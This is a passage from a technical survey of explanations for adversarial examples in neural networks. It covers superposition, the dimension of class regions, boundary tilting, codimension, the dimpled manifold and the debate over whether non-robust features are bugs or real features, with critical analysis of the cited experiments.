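The experiments used Elhage and colleagues' toy model with 100 features and 20 dimensions. The network compresses the features and then tries to reconstruct them, so it has no classes or decision boundaries. An attack's success is measured by how much it increases the reconstruction error. Superposition is measured as the sum of the squares of all the weights that store the features, divided by the number of dimensions. Since a stored feature's direction has a length of about 1, this is roughly the number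 of stored features per dimension.

First they varied the amount of superposition by training 30 networks on data with different levels of sparsity. Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dipped when the features formed opposite pairs. Gorton and Lewis don't explain this dip, but a likely reason is that activating one feature in a pair produces a negative value for the other, which the network's ReLU sets to zero.

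Changing the sparsity also changes the data used to test the attacks. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make the effect look smaller, because sparser inputs leave fewer ReLUs open to attack. Their next experiment avoided the problem by keeping the data the same and using adversarial training to make the networks more robust, which reduced the number of features per dimension. In the pair of networks they examined most closely, the standard network had about twice as much interference as the robust one. The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of the features probably matters as well as their number.

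*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, by Elimadi (2026), repeats the second experiment and finds the same reduction. The adversarially trained networks stored fewer features, and the ones they dropped tended to interfere more with the rest. Elimadi then made 30 of the 100 features strong, with values up to 6, and 70 weak, with values up to 0.2. Adversarial training removed exactly the 70 weak ones at all four levels of sparsity. Elimadi equates these with non-robust features, patterns that are useful for prediction but easy to disrupt. However, the design nearly guaranteed this result. The attack budget was a tenth of the average input length, several times the highest value of a weak feature, so an attack could easily erase or fake one. Dropping the weak features also reduced the network's accuracy very little.

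### Measuring superposition in larger networks

Nobody knows the full list of features in a large network, so researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on several ResNet18 networks for ImageNet, one trained normally and the others trained adversarially with increasing l2 budgets. For a given number of active directions, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, since a layer with fewer overlapping features should be easier to rebuild.

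They also found that attacks activate more of the autoencoder's directions. In the last stage of the network, an average of 126 directions were active for ordinary images and 351 for PGD images. We would expect this increase if attacks exploit many overlapping features at once, but FGSM images activated only 128. An autoencoder trained on ordinary images may also need more directions to describe any unusual activation.

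The reconstruction error has a similar weakness. Gorton and Lewis write that they can't think of anything other than superposition that would lower it, but a study of language models suggests that using fewer features may lower it too. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, trained copies of GPT-2 Small further on the same text, some of them with attacks on the vectors that represent the words. The autoencoder's error was 2.65% lower for the most robust copy that met the study's criteria than for the standard one. On a task that requires identifying who receives something in a sentence, 1,196 autoencoder features were active in the robust copy and 1,612 in the standard one.

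Elimadi found the same trend with a measure that doesn't need an autoencoder. The more robust the copy, the more the variance of its activations was concentrated in a few directions. This makes it less likely that the lower error is a quirk of autoencoder training. But such activations are easier to reconstruct whether or not the features overlap, so the lower error doesn't necessarily mean less interference.

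The strongest evidence against a simple link comes from Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They also used sparse autoencoders, but counted features by how evenly the activity is spread. If p_i is feature i's share of the total activation, the effective number of features is

F = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i)

If 100 features are equally active, F is 100, and if one feature accounts for nearly all the activity, F is close to 1. Their measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons.

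Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training can increase or reduce superposition, depending on the task and the size of the network, whereas it should always reduce superposition if superposition causes vulnerability. In small networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training increased the effective number of features by up to 100% when there were two classes and reduced it by up to 60% when there were ten. Larger networks were more likely to gain features. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their features, while the number in the late layers grew up to fourfold. That increase disappeared when the researchers made the network a quarter as wide.

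These results may be compatible with those of Gorton and Lewis, whose ResNet18 networks had to distinguish 1,000 classes. If Bereska and colleagues are right, a hard task like this should force a small network to give up features. Their measure, F, can rise when a network uses the same features more evenly, without storing any new ones, and its value depends on how well the autoencoder works. They recommend using it only for comparisons.

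### Is superposition necessary?

Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, and their toy experiments support this. Superposition clearly isn't necessary, though. For example, suppose a linear classifier separates two classes of CIFAR-sized images by their average brightness, with the boundary at 0.50. If an image has an average of 0.51, lowering every pixel value by slightly more than 0.01 changes its label, and a person would hardly notice. The classifier uses one feature in one dimension, so no other feature can interfere with it.

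It is still unclear how much superposition contributes to vulnerability in networks that do use it. In their 2026 survey, Shi and colleagues conclude that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but that nobody has established how common the mechanism is in deep networks. All the ResNet18 and GPT-2 evidence concerns the effect of robustness on the supposed signs of superposition. Gorton and Lewis say they couldn't test whether superposition affects robustness because they had no way to change superposition in a real network.

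The experiment on transformers with a narrow last layer comes closest to that test. Widening the layer greatly reduced the overlap between classes but barely improved robustness. This is evidence that the last layer isn't the main source of adversarial vulnerability. The earlier layers may still have stored many overlapping features, which the experiment didn't change. A better test would reduce the overlap throughout a network while keeping its width and accuracy the same, then measure how far the decision boundary moves.

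## How much of image space each class occupies

The attacks in earlier sections start from real images and measure the distance to the boundary. Even the 50 perpendicular directions that Paiton and colleagues followed cover only a small part of the space around each image. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) tried to measure how far each class extends across the whole space of possible images. They found that a class spreads out in almost every direction. They argue that this puts every image close to every class, and that this closeness is the basic cause of adversarial examples.

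### Sampling a perceptual manifold

Salvatore and colleagues define a network's perceptual manifold for class c as the set of all valid images to which it gives that label with more than 90% confidence:

M_c = { x : p_c(x) > 0.9 }

This is the confident part of the decision region. They sample it as follows:

1. Start with static, in which every pixel value is a random number between 0 and 1.
2. Take a small step in the direction that most increases log p_c.
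3. Clip any pixel value that has left the valid range.
4. Repeat until p_c passes 0.9.

The procedure is in effect a targeted attack on images of random noise. The researchers collected a million samples per class and estimated the dimension of each resulting point cloud in two ways.

The participation ratio uses the variances λ_1, …, λ_D of the samples along D perpendicular directions, which are the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix:

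PR = (Σ λ_j)² / Σ λ_j²

If the samples vary equally in d directions and not at all in the others, PR is d. Directions with little variance barely raise it. A variance of 100 in one direction and 1 in each of 100 others gives a PR of only about 4.

The two-nearest-neighbour estimate compares each sample's distance to its closest neighbour, r_1, with its distance to the second closest, r_2. On a d-dimensional surface, the chance that r_2/r_1 exceeds m is m^(−d), so the two distances are almost equal when d is large. The median ratio is 1.035 in 20 dimensions and 1.0014 in 500. The number of samples needed for an accurate estimate grows exponentially with d, so the networks' figures are lower bounds.

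The table compares the perceptual manifolds with natural photographs of the same classes.

| Network | Numbers per image | PR, network | PR, photographs | Neighbour estimate, network | Neighbour estimate, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 | – | – |
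| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | about 2,650 | 10–11 | at least 412 | 21–23 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |

Both classifiers had standard training. For ImageNet, the researchers lowered the confidence threshold to 80%. CLIP has no fixed list of classes, so they required a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 between the image and a text such as "a photo of a bedroom". This is strict, since a real photograph typically scores about 0.3 against a vague description, and static scores about 0.25. As a control, they also tried a string of random letters. Its manifold had nearly the same dimension as those of the meaningful texts, and samples from all of the manifolds looked like noise.

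### Eighteen networks compared

If high dimension causes vulnerability, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional manifolds. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. The average participation ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, reaching about 250 for the most robust networks. The squared l2 distance that a static image had to move to reach the manifold rose from nearly zero for the highest-dimensional manifolds to about 600 for the lowest-dimensional ones. Both trends are clear in the plots and also appeared on ImageNet, but the paper gives no correlation coefficients. The researchers left out networks with masked gradients, and their search failed for one class in each of two other networks.

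The classes differed greatly. In a network with a robust accuracy of 71%, the manifolds for horse, dog and deer had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80, and some of their samples were recognizable pictures of the animals. In a network with a robust accuracy of 43%, the ratios ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and every sample looked like noise. A network can therefore become considerably more robust while one of its classes still has 98% of the maximum dimension. Even in the most robust networks, the manifolds' main directions of variation overlapped with those of photographs only slightly more than expected by chance.

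### From dimension to distance

To explain why dimension should affect distance, Salvatore and colleagues model the manifold as a d-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre. If each coordinate of a point and of the centre is a random number between 0 and 1, their difference has a variance of 1/6. The ellipsoid has no thickness in D − d of the directions, so these add (D − d)/6 to the expected squared distance. In the other d directions, the point is typically √(d/6) from the centre and has to cover only the part of this that lies outside the ellipsoid:

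squared distance ≈ (D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The researchers drew the radii at random between 6 and 30, which makes R about 19.3. For d = 20, the squared distance is about 509, close to the 512 expected between two random points.

At the other extreme, the formula gives about 13 for d = 3,060 and 11 for d = 3,072, but the paper reports about 50 for a full-dimensional ellipsoid. The derivation replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere of radius R, which ignores how far a point may stick out along the short axes. Solving for the nearest point on the ellipsoid itself gives about 52, so the reported 50 is right for the model and the formula is a poor approximation at high d.

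Neither figure accounts for how small adversarial perturbations are. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while the median perturbation SuperDeepFool needed was 0.09 on a standard network with the same WideResNet architecture. Even if the radii were infinite, a 3,060-dimensional manifold would be about 1.4 away. In the model, a region gets closer to a typical point as it extends in more directions, but real boundaries must be close to photographs for some further reason.

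### The effect of starting from static

The samples may look high-dimensional simply because they start as static. For N independent images of pure static, with no gradient ascent at all, the expected participation ratio is about

D / (1 + D/N)

With a million images, this figure is 3,063 for CIFAR-10 and 130,800 for ImageNet, almost exactly what Salvatore and colleagues found for the standard networks. Gradient ascent had hardly changed how the samples were spread out. This means a small change to almost any static image can make the networks confidently classify it as "cat", but the distance measurements already show that. The random-letter control fits the same explanation, since the text would make little difference if the static supplied nearly all the variation.

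The link between dimension and distance is also partly automatic, because the samples start as static and can lose its dimension only by moving a long way.

Salvatore and colleagues partly answered this by repeating the distance measurement for the truck class, starting from photographs of things other than trucks. The distances were slightly shorter than those from static and closely correlated with them. But they did not report the dimension of the samples that started from photographs.

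*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study involving two of the same researchers, comes closer to settling the question. The researchers took random flat slices through CIFAR-10 training images and searched each slice for an image that the network assigned to a different, chosen class with 50% confidence. In the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images, two flat subspaces generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least 3,072. If slices need d dimensions to reach a class reliably, the class therefore has about 3,072 − d dimensions. Slices with fewer than 72 dimensions were enough for every class, so each class had more than 3,000. Choosing the starting images differently had no effect.

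The high dimension is therefore not just a product of static. But this method counts the directions in which a search can reach a class, regardless of distance. A region behind a flat boundary would score close to the maximum even if the boundary were very far away, because nearly every slice would eventually cross it.

Neither method measures volume. A classifier can't assign two classes probabilities above 90% for the same input, so ten classes can't each fill most of image space. Halving the width of a cloud of samples in every direction leaves its participation ratio unchanged, but in 3,072 dimensions it divides the volume by about 10^925.

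### Robust classifiers with high-dimensional classes

Tanay and Griffin's toy problem shows that high dimension doesn't always make a classifier fragile. Their images are 100 by 100 pixels, with static on the left half and solid black or solid white on the right. A linear classifier trained on these images learned to ignore the left half and average the right. To change its label, an attacker has to turn the right half grey, which anyone would notice.

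In Salvatore and colleagues' sampling procedure, gradient ascent on this classifier would start from static and brighten or darken every pixel on the right by about the same amount until the classifier was confident. Adding the same shift to every sample doesn't change their covariance, so the participation ratio would stay close to 10,000. The claim that robustness requires low-dimensional classes therefore can't hold for every classification problem, although it might still hold for photographs.

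Another difficulty is that robust networks often fall short of the 90% threshold even when they classify an image correctly. Their confidence on CIFAR-10 test images is typically 60% to 70%, whereas standard networks often give 95% or more. A robust network's perceptual manifold therefore probably excludes many ordinary photographs of the class. Multiplying all the logits by a constant would change the confidence, and so the manifold, without moving any decision boundary. These differences in confidence could explain some of the correlation across the 18 networks. Rescaling each network's logits to give the same average confidence would show how much.

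Fort and colleagues also found the opposite relationship, in which networks with higher-dimensional classes were more robust to random noise and to 15 other kinds of image corruption. Dimension increased with the width of the network and the size of the training set, and it fell when they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels. They studied ordinary distortions rather than attacks, so their findings don't directly contradict the 2026 results. But a network that has memorized random labels is no closer to human perception than a properly trained one, so low dimension alone is not a sign of human-like perception.

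### What people would accept as a dog

The comparison with people is also uneven. Salvatore and colleagues search for any image that a network accepts, but use only photographs to represent human perception. A person would also recognize a dog in a sketch or in a photograph covered in static. Strictly speaking, the set of images that a person accepts has all 3,072 dimensions, because a picture of a dog still shows a dog after a tiny change to any pixel.

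How much this affects the participation ratio depends on how much noise people tolerate. Suppose the photographs of a class have a participation ratio of 10 and each pixel value has a variance of 0.06. Blending each photograph half and half with its own random static raises the ratio to about 56, and a blend with 70% static raises it to about 590. People could probably still recognize many dogs in the first blend but few in the second. The ratio for human judgments may therefore be several times higher than 10, but this calculation gives no reason to think it approaches 3,060.

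### Boundary tilting

Three older accounts start from how natural images are arranged in image space rather than from the size of the network's regions. They assume that these images lie on or near a data manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than image space. For example, a face can change in pose, lighting and expression, but no combination of these changes turns it into random noise.

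According to Tanay and Griffin, adversarial examples arise because the boundary can tilt in directions in which photographs hardly vary. For a linear classifier, they compare the boundary with one that lies halfway between the average images of two classes, perpendicular to the line between them. If the averages are 2s apart and the boundary tilts by an angle δ around the midpoint, its distance from each average is

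s cos δ

As the tilt δ approaches 90°, the boundary comes arbitrarily close to both classes, but accuracy doesn't necessarily fall. In one example, the images vary a million times less in the direction of the tilt than in the direction that separates the classes. Increasing the tilt from 9° to 81° changes the labels of only 0.2% of the images, but brings the boundary about six times closer to the class averages.

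This account predicts that adversarial perturbations point in low-variance directions and that overfitting makes them shorter. Tanay and Griffin tested it by training linear classifiers to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s with seven strengths of regularization, a penalty that discourages overfitting. As they weakened the penalty, the boundary's tilt grew from 4° to 83°. Test error was lowest in the middle of the range. As the penalty weakened further, the boundary tilted mainly in low-variance directions, and the perturbations became smaller and looked like noise. In an extreme case, they rescaled the data to have equal variance in every direction before training. The resulting classifier made errors on only 1.5% of test images, but a change of about 10^−18 was enough to flip a label.

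Enlarging the digits from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 gave the images 51 times as many dimensions. The perturbations needed to make the classifier mislabel 99% of the images changed pixels by about 0.16 (root mean square) at both sizes. This is good evidence that the number of pixels alone doesn't determine vulnerability.

Tanay and Griffin only suggested that something similar happens in deep networks. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends the idea, conjecturing that adversarial training removes the tilt. But Mickisch and colleagues' measurements during training suggest that overfitting isn't the whole explanation in deep networks.

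### Codimension

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, emphasize codimension, the number of dimensions of image space minus the number of dimensions of the data manifold. A network learns the right labels on the manifold during training. To be robust to perturbations of length ε, it must also correctly classify every point within ε of the manifold. These points form a region with the full dimension of image space, and higher codimension gives an attacker more directions in which to leave the manifold.

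The distinctive prediction is that a network should become more vulnerable even when the extra dimensions contain no information. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested this with two classes of points on concentric circles with radii of 1 and 3. An ideal boundary stays 1 unit from both circles however many empty dimensions surround them. The standard networks did not learn such a boundary, and their robustness fell steadily as the number of added dimensions rose to 500. The enlarged digits are consistent with this result because enlarging an image also increases the distance between the classes, whereas the circles stayed 2 units apart.

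High codimension doesn't make vulnerability inevitable, however. In a second experiment, the classes were two parallel planes. Adversarially trained networks became easier to fool as the codimension grew, while a classifier that copied the label of the nearest training point classified every attacked point correctly. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also proved that this classifier is robust if the training points cover the manifold densely enough. Increasing the number of training points from 450 to 6,498 helped the networks, but they still did worse than the nearest-point classifier with 450.

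They attribute the networks' difficulty to adversarial training, which protects a ball around each training point. As the codimension increases, these balls cover a vanishing share of the tube's volume. But this explanation pessimistically assumes that the network learns nothing useful outside the balls.

The researchers also measured the direction of FGSM perturbations on the circles. With one dimension beyond the circle's own, 88% of the perturbations were within 10° of perpendicular to the circle, compared with 11% of random directions. With 500 extra dimensions, 93% of the perturbations were that close to perpendicular, but so were more than 99% of random directions. When the manifold has only a small share of the dimensions, we can learn little about the network from finding that attacks leave the manifold at a steep angle.

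### The dimpled manifold

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel describe how a boundary might come to lie so close to the data. In the first phase of training, clinging, the boundary quickly moves towards the data manifold and roughly follows its shape. In the slower dimpling phase, it develops shallow dents that put each training image on the correct side. The logits change steeply perpendicular to the manifold, because this lets the network classify the images correctly with only gentle dents. The shortest way across the boundary is therefore straight off the manifold, so the perturbation doesn't look like the class it produces. In this account, adversarial training deepens the dents.

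Unlike the other two accounts, this one predicts that the boundary distance changes in two phases. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell rapidly during the first few epochs and then fluctuated without falling further. Mickisch and colleagues' results on Fashion-MNIST fit less well, because the distance rose at first and never levelled off.

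If this account is right, the boundary should also be much closer in directions off the manifold than along it. Shamir and colleagues estimated the manifold's local directions with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds it. They then ran PGD without restrictions, only off the manifold, and only along it. The table gives the average l2 length of the perturbations from each run. The last column uses the √(d/m) rule from the section on universal perturbations to give the ratio expected if the manifold were a random subspace of the same dimension.

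| Images | Manifold dimensions | Unrestricted | Off the manifold | Along the manifold | Along ÷ unrestricted | Ratio for a random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 3.68 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 0.30 | 0.305 | 1.87 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 | 0.149 | 0.152 | 0.849 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

Causing a misclassification by moving along the manifold takes about four to six times the distance of an unrestricted perturbation, but moving within a random subspace would give much the same ratio. Only the CIFAR-10 ratio is higher than chance. The angles between the unrestricted perturbations and the manifold show the same pattern. These measurements therefore don't show that networks are especially sensitive to perturbations that leave the manifold.

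The autoencoder may be too inaccurate to reveal such a preference. Its rebuilt CIFAR-10 images differed from the originals by an average of 7.9 units, 26 times the length of the unrestricted perturbations, so its local directions may differ from those of the true manifold. They do seem to capture something meaningful, though. An attack restricted to these directions changed a picture of a plane by recolouring the plane and shortening its wings, which made it look more like a bird.

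### Adversarial examples on the data manifold

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) tested whether an attack could fool a network without leaving the manifold, using images whose manifold they knew exactly. A program drew the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, then shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them. The attack could adjust the program's settings but not change the letter, so every result was a genuine picture of that letter.

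The attack still found images that the network misclassified, although they were harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. The researchers found similar errors for handwritten characters, clothing and faces, but there they had to approximate the manifold with trained image generators, and some of the results, especially the faces, didn't look realistic.

When Stutz and colleagues increased the training set from 250 to 40,000 images, the success rate of attacks on the manifold fell along with test error, while that of ordinary PGD attacks hardly changed. They conclude that errors on the manifold are generalization errors, the same kind a network makes on new test images, but found by deliberate search.

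Boundary tilting, codimension and the dimpled manifold could still help explain ordinary attacks, but none accounts for these errors on the manifold. Salvatore and colleagues cite this as an advantage of their explanation, which allows for adversarial examples both on and off the manifold.

But their explanation also has trouble accounting for the effect of training data. Fort and colleagues found that larger training sets produce higher-dimensional classes. If higher dimension made networks easier to fool, ordinary attacks should succeed more often as the training set grows, but in Stutz and colleagues' experiments they did not. This counts against the idea that dimension alone determines how vulnerable a network is, though not decisively, because the two studies used different images and networks.

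## Whether adversarial errors reflect real features of the data

The geometric explanations in the previous section mostly treat adversarial examples as flaws in the boundary, which lies closer to an image than it needs to. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes instead that many of these errors come from faint patterns in photographs that people can't see but that do predict the class. Networks learn these patterns because doing so improves accuracy, and attacks exploit them. If this is right, the altered image contains some of the evidence that the network normally uses for the wrong class, so the label isn't arbitrary.

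### Useful patterns that are easy to reverse

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. Suppose there are two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and f averages zero. The feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

Here E is the average over images. The feature is robust if the average stays positive even when an attacker changes every image as harmfully as the budget allows:

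E[ min y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust feature helps a classifier predict the label, but a small adversarial change to the input can make it misleading. For example, suppose every CIFAR-sized image in one class contains a faint checkerboard that shifts each pixel value by 0.01, and images in the other class contain the reverse checkerboard. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 hides the pattern from people. But over 3,072 pixel values the checkerboard has an l2 length of 0.55, while the noise in that direction is only about 0.1, so a classifier that uses the pattern would almost never be wrong. An attacker can turn one checkerboard into the other by changing each pixel value by 0.02, which is within the usual limit of 8/255.

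Ilyas and colleagues analyse two classes with normally distributed measurements and find that the most accurate boundary can be very close to the data. Suppose one measurement averages +1 or −1 depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 1, and another averages +0.1 or −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.03. A classifier that uses only the first measurement is right 84% of the time, and its boundary is 1 unit from each class average. The best classifier that uses both is right more than 99.9% of the time, but its boundary is 0.11 units from each average, and more training data would not move it. Tanay and Griffin instead attribute the closeness to overfitting, which tilts the boundary towards the images.

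### Training on images with the wrong labels

To test whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on images that appear to have the wrong labels:

1. Train a standard network on ordinary images.
2. Choose a target class for each training image.
3. Use PGD to find a small perturbation that makes the network give the image the target label.
4. Save the perturbed image with the target class as its label.
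5. Train a new network on these images alone, then test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

In one version, they chose each target class at random. In the other, the target was always the next class in the list, so the target was "frog" for every dog and "deer" for every cat. The l2 budget was 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's animal classes into nine larger ones. The table shows accuracy on ordinary test images.

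| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, next class as label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Because the labels are random, the visible object doesn't predict the label, and the perturbation is the main thing the new network can learn from. If perturbations exploited only quirks of the first network, the new one would learn to detect those quirks. That wouldn't help it classify ordinary images, so its CIFAR-10 accuracy would be about 10%.

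The fixed version is a harder test because the visible object predicts a specific wrong label. A network that learned from visible objects would call every test dog a frog and get nothing right. The new network instead gave 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images their correct label and only 16.2% the next label in the list. When the perturbations came from an adversarially trained network, which small changes seldom fool, 5.8% of the test images got their correct label and 65.5% got the next one.

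The experiment needed targeted attacks because untargeted attacks turn many dogs into cats. A new network could then have learned to predict the assigned label from the visible dog. The results show that perturbations aimed at a class contain patterns that predict that class. Perturbations from untargeted attacks can be much smaller and may contain less of this predictive information.

Non-robust features could also explain transfer, since networks trained on similar data would learn similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-label images. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from these images. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggest that boundaries near different images share directions because networks rely on simple, brittle features.

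### Leaked evidence and copied knowledge

In August 2019, the online journal *Distill* published several replies to the paper, along with its authors' responses. In one reply, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) pointed out that a perturbation can also contain a little robust evidence. For example, a robust feature might be +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack might be able to change it by at most 0.1. If the labels are assigned at random, the feature is initially unrelated to them. The attack then raises the feature by 0.1 on every image labelled "cat" and lowers it by 0.1 on every image labelled "dog", which creates a weak but consistent correlation.

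Goh measured this leakage by training a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when trained on the random-label images but only 6.8% when trained on the fixed-label ones. Leakage therefore explains some of the success with random labels, possibly more than a linear classifier can detect, but not the success with fixed labels.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) argued that a network trained on another network's adversarial errors is indirectly copying that network, and that this copying doesn't require perturbations. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for just two epochs, used it to relabel the training set, and kept only the 18,768 images it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered, mislabelled images reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. In another test, a network trained on pictures of clothing that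 a digit classifier had labelled learned to classify handwritten digits with 91% accuracy.

The reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) accepts that the new network copies features from the old one, but argues that copying could produce good test accuracy only if those features were useful on ordinary images. Wallace's mislabelled images may also teach visible features. A half-trained network might call a horse on grass a frog because frogs often appear on green backgrounds, and the new network could learn the link between green and frogs. Learning from visible features in this way wouldn't work in the fixed-label experiment, where each visible class always has the same wrong label.

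A later theoretical result partly supports both sides. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* proves that, for very wide two-layer networks, perturbations contain enough class information for a new network to learn from them. The proof holds for any data distribution, so it doesn't depend on images having special brittle patterns. A new network may therefore learn from perturbations partly because they reflect what the first network learned about its training data in general.

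### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples carry no such features. He changed the attack so that it had to fool one network f without fooling ten others, f_1 to f_10, trained on the same data from different random starting points. For a target class t and correct class y, the attack minimizes

L(f, x + δ, t) + average of L(f_i, x + δ, y)

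The first term pushes f towards the target, while the second keeps the other networks' predictions correct. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-label experiment on CIFAR-10. "Transfer" in the table is how often the attack also produced the target label in a newly trained network. The last two columns show what a network trained on the perturbed images predicted for ordinary test images.

| Attack | Transfer | Correct label | Next label in the list |
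|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, l-infinity | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, l-infinity | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, l2 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, l2 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Both attacks fooled the original network at least 98% of the time, but only training on the ordinary PGD images enabled the new network to label unperturbed images correctly. This also counts against the idea that any set of examples labelled by a network is enough to copy it. However, with ordinary l-infinity PGD, the new network's labels matched the visible object more often than the hidden pattern, the reverse of what Ilyas and colleagues found. How strongly networks prefer non-robust features therefore depends on the attack and its budget.

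Nakkiran also built a problem in which adversarial errors come from overfitting alone. The images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But a change of 0.01 fooled a ResNet-18 on almost every test image after it had trained long enough to memorize nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones. After one epoch, the network was still robust.

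Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had argued that fixing flaws such as overfitting wouldn't eliminate adversarial examples, because some useful features are themselves brittle. They said they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. Nakkiran's results are compatible with this, since they show that some adversarial examples come from useful features and some don't, but not how common each kind is.

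### What makes a feature real

Nakkiran also objected to the definition of a non-robust feature. For any robust feature, one can construct another that has the same value on every natural image but changes abruptly at nearby inputs that are not natural images. The second feature is useful and non-robust, even though it captures nothing new about the data. Every dataset therefore has non-robust features by this definition, and the important question is which ones networks learn.

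Engstrom and colleagues concede that their definition is too broad but argue that their experiment is stricter than the definition. If a network's feature combined a robust signal with a brittle term that doesn't help to predict the class, an attack would reverse only the brittle term. The robust signal in the fixed-label images would then point to the wrong class. A network trained on those images would therefore do badly on ordinary ones, but the actual network did well.

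Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, proposed that a feature counts as useful only if it helps several kinds of learning. They made two versions of CIFAR-10, one intended to contain only robust features and the other only non-robust ones. They trained an ordinary classifier on each version, along with three self-supervised systems, which learn from images without labels. One learned to match altered copies of the same image, one to fill in hidden patches, and one to remove noise. They then trained a linear classifier on each system's representations and compared its accuracy with the result for the same system trained on ordinary images.

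In the worst case, the robust version reached 79% of the accuracy obtained with ordinary images, and the non-robust version only 31%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for one kind of training rather than real features. Adversarial examples also transferred well between architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained in different ways.

This standard differs from the one in the original claim. A system trained without labels gains little from learning a faint pattern when it could represent the plainly visible object, whereas a classifier learns the pattern because it predicts the label. A pattern can therefore be real evidence about the class and still be useless for filling in a missing patch. The experiment does show that these patterns are less general than visible shapes and textures, and that whether a network uses them depends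 on how it was trained.

Attempts to remove non-robust features from a dataset have only partly succeeded. Ilyas and colleagues made images that matched the originals in the last layer of an adversarially trained network, then used standard training to fit a new network to them. The new network's robust accuracy was 48% at an l2 budget of 0.25, compared with 4% for a standard network and 82% for the adversarially trained one. At a budget of 0.5, it fell to 22%. Li and colleagues take such drops in accuracy as evidence that the data aren't the only source of vulnerability.

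Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) suggest another reason in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They repeated the procedure and found that attacks on the new network still mostly exploited predictive patterns. The network had apparently learned brittle patterns from images that were supposed to contain only robust ones.

### How common each kind is

Crawford and colleagues also estimated how many adversarial examples exploit predictive patterns and how many exploit flaws in a single network, which they call adversarial bugs. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points and measured how much each perturbation changed the copies' average prediction. They divided this change by the typical difference in prediction between ordinary images of the two classes. A score of 1 means the perturbation changes the prediction as much as replacing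 the image with one from the wrong class, while a score near 0 means it barely changes the prediction.

The table shows the share of successful targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.10 and are therefore probably bugs. Sharpness-aware minimization is a training method that favours weights for which the loss stays low when the weights change slightly.

| l-infinity budget | Standard training | Sharpness-aware minimization | Adversarial training |
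|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

In standard networks, bugs are common at very small perturbation budgets and almost absent at the usual 8/255. This resolves much of the dispute between Ilyas and Nakkiran, who were each right about part of the evidence. The mix of bugs and features depends on the size of the perturbation and how the network was trained. Crawford and colleagues also reproduced the central results of both papers.

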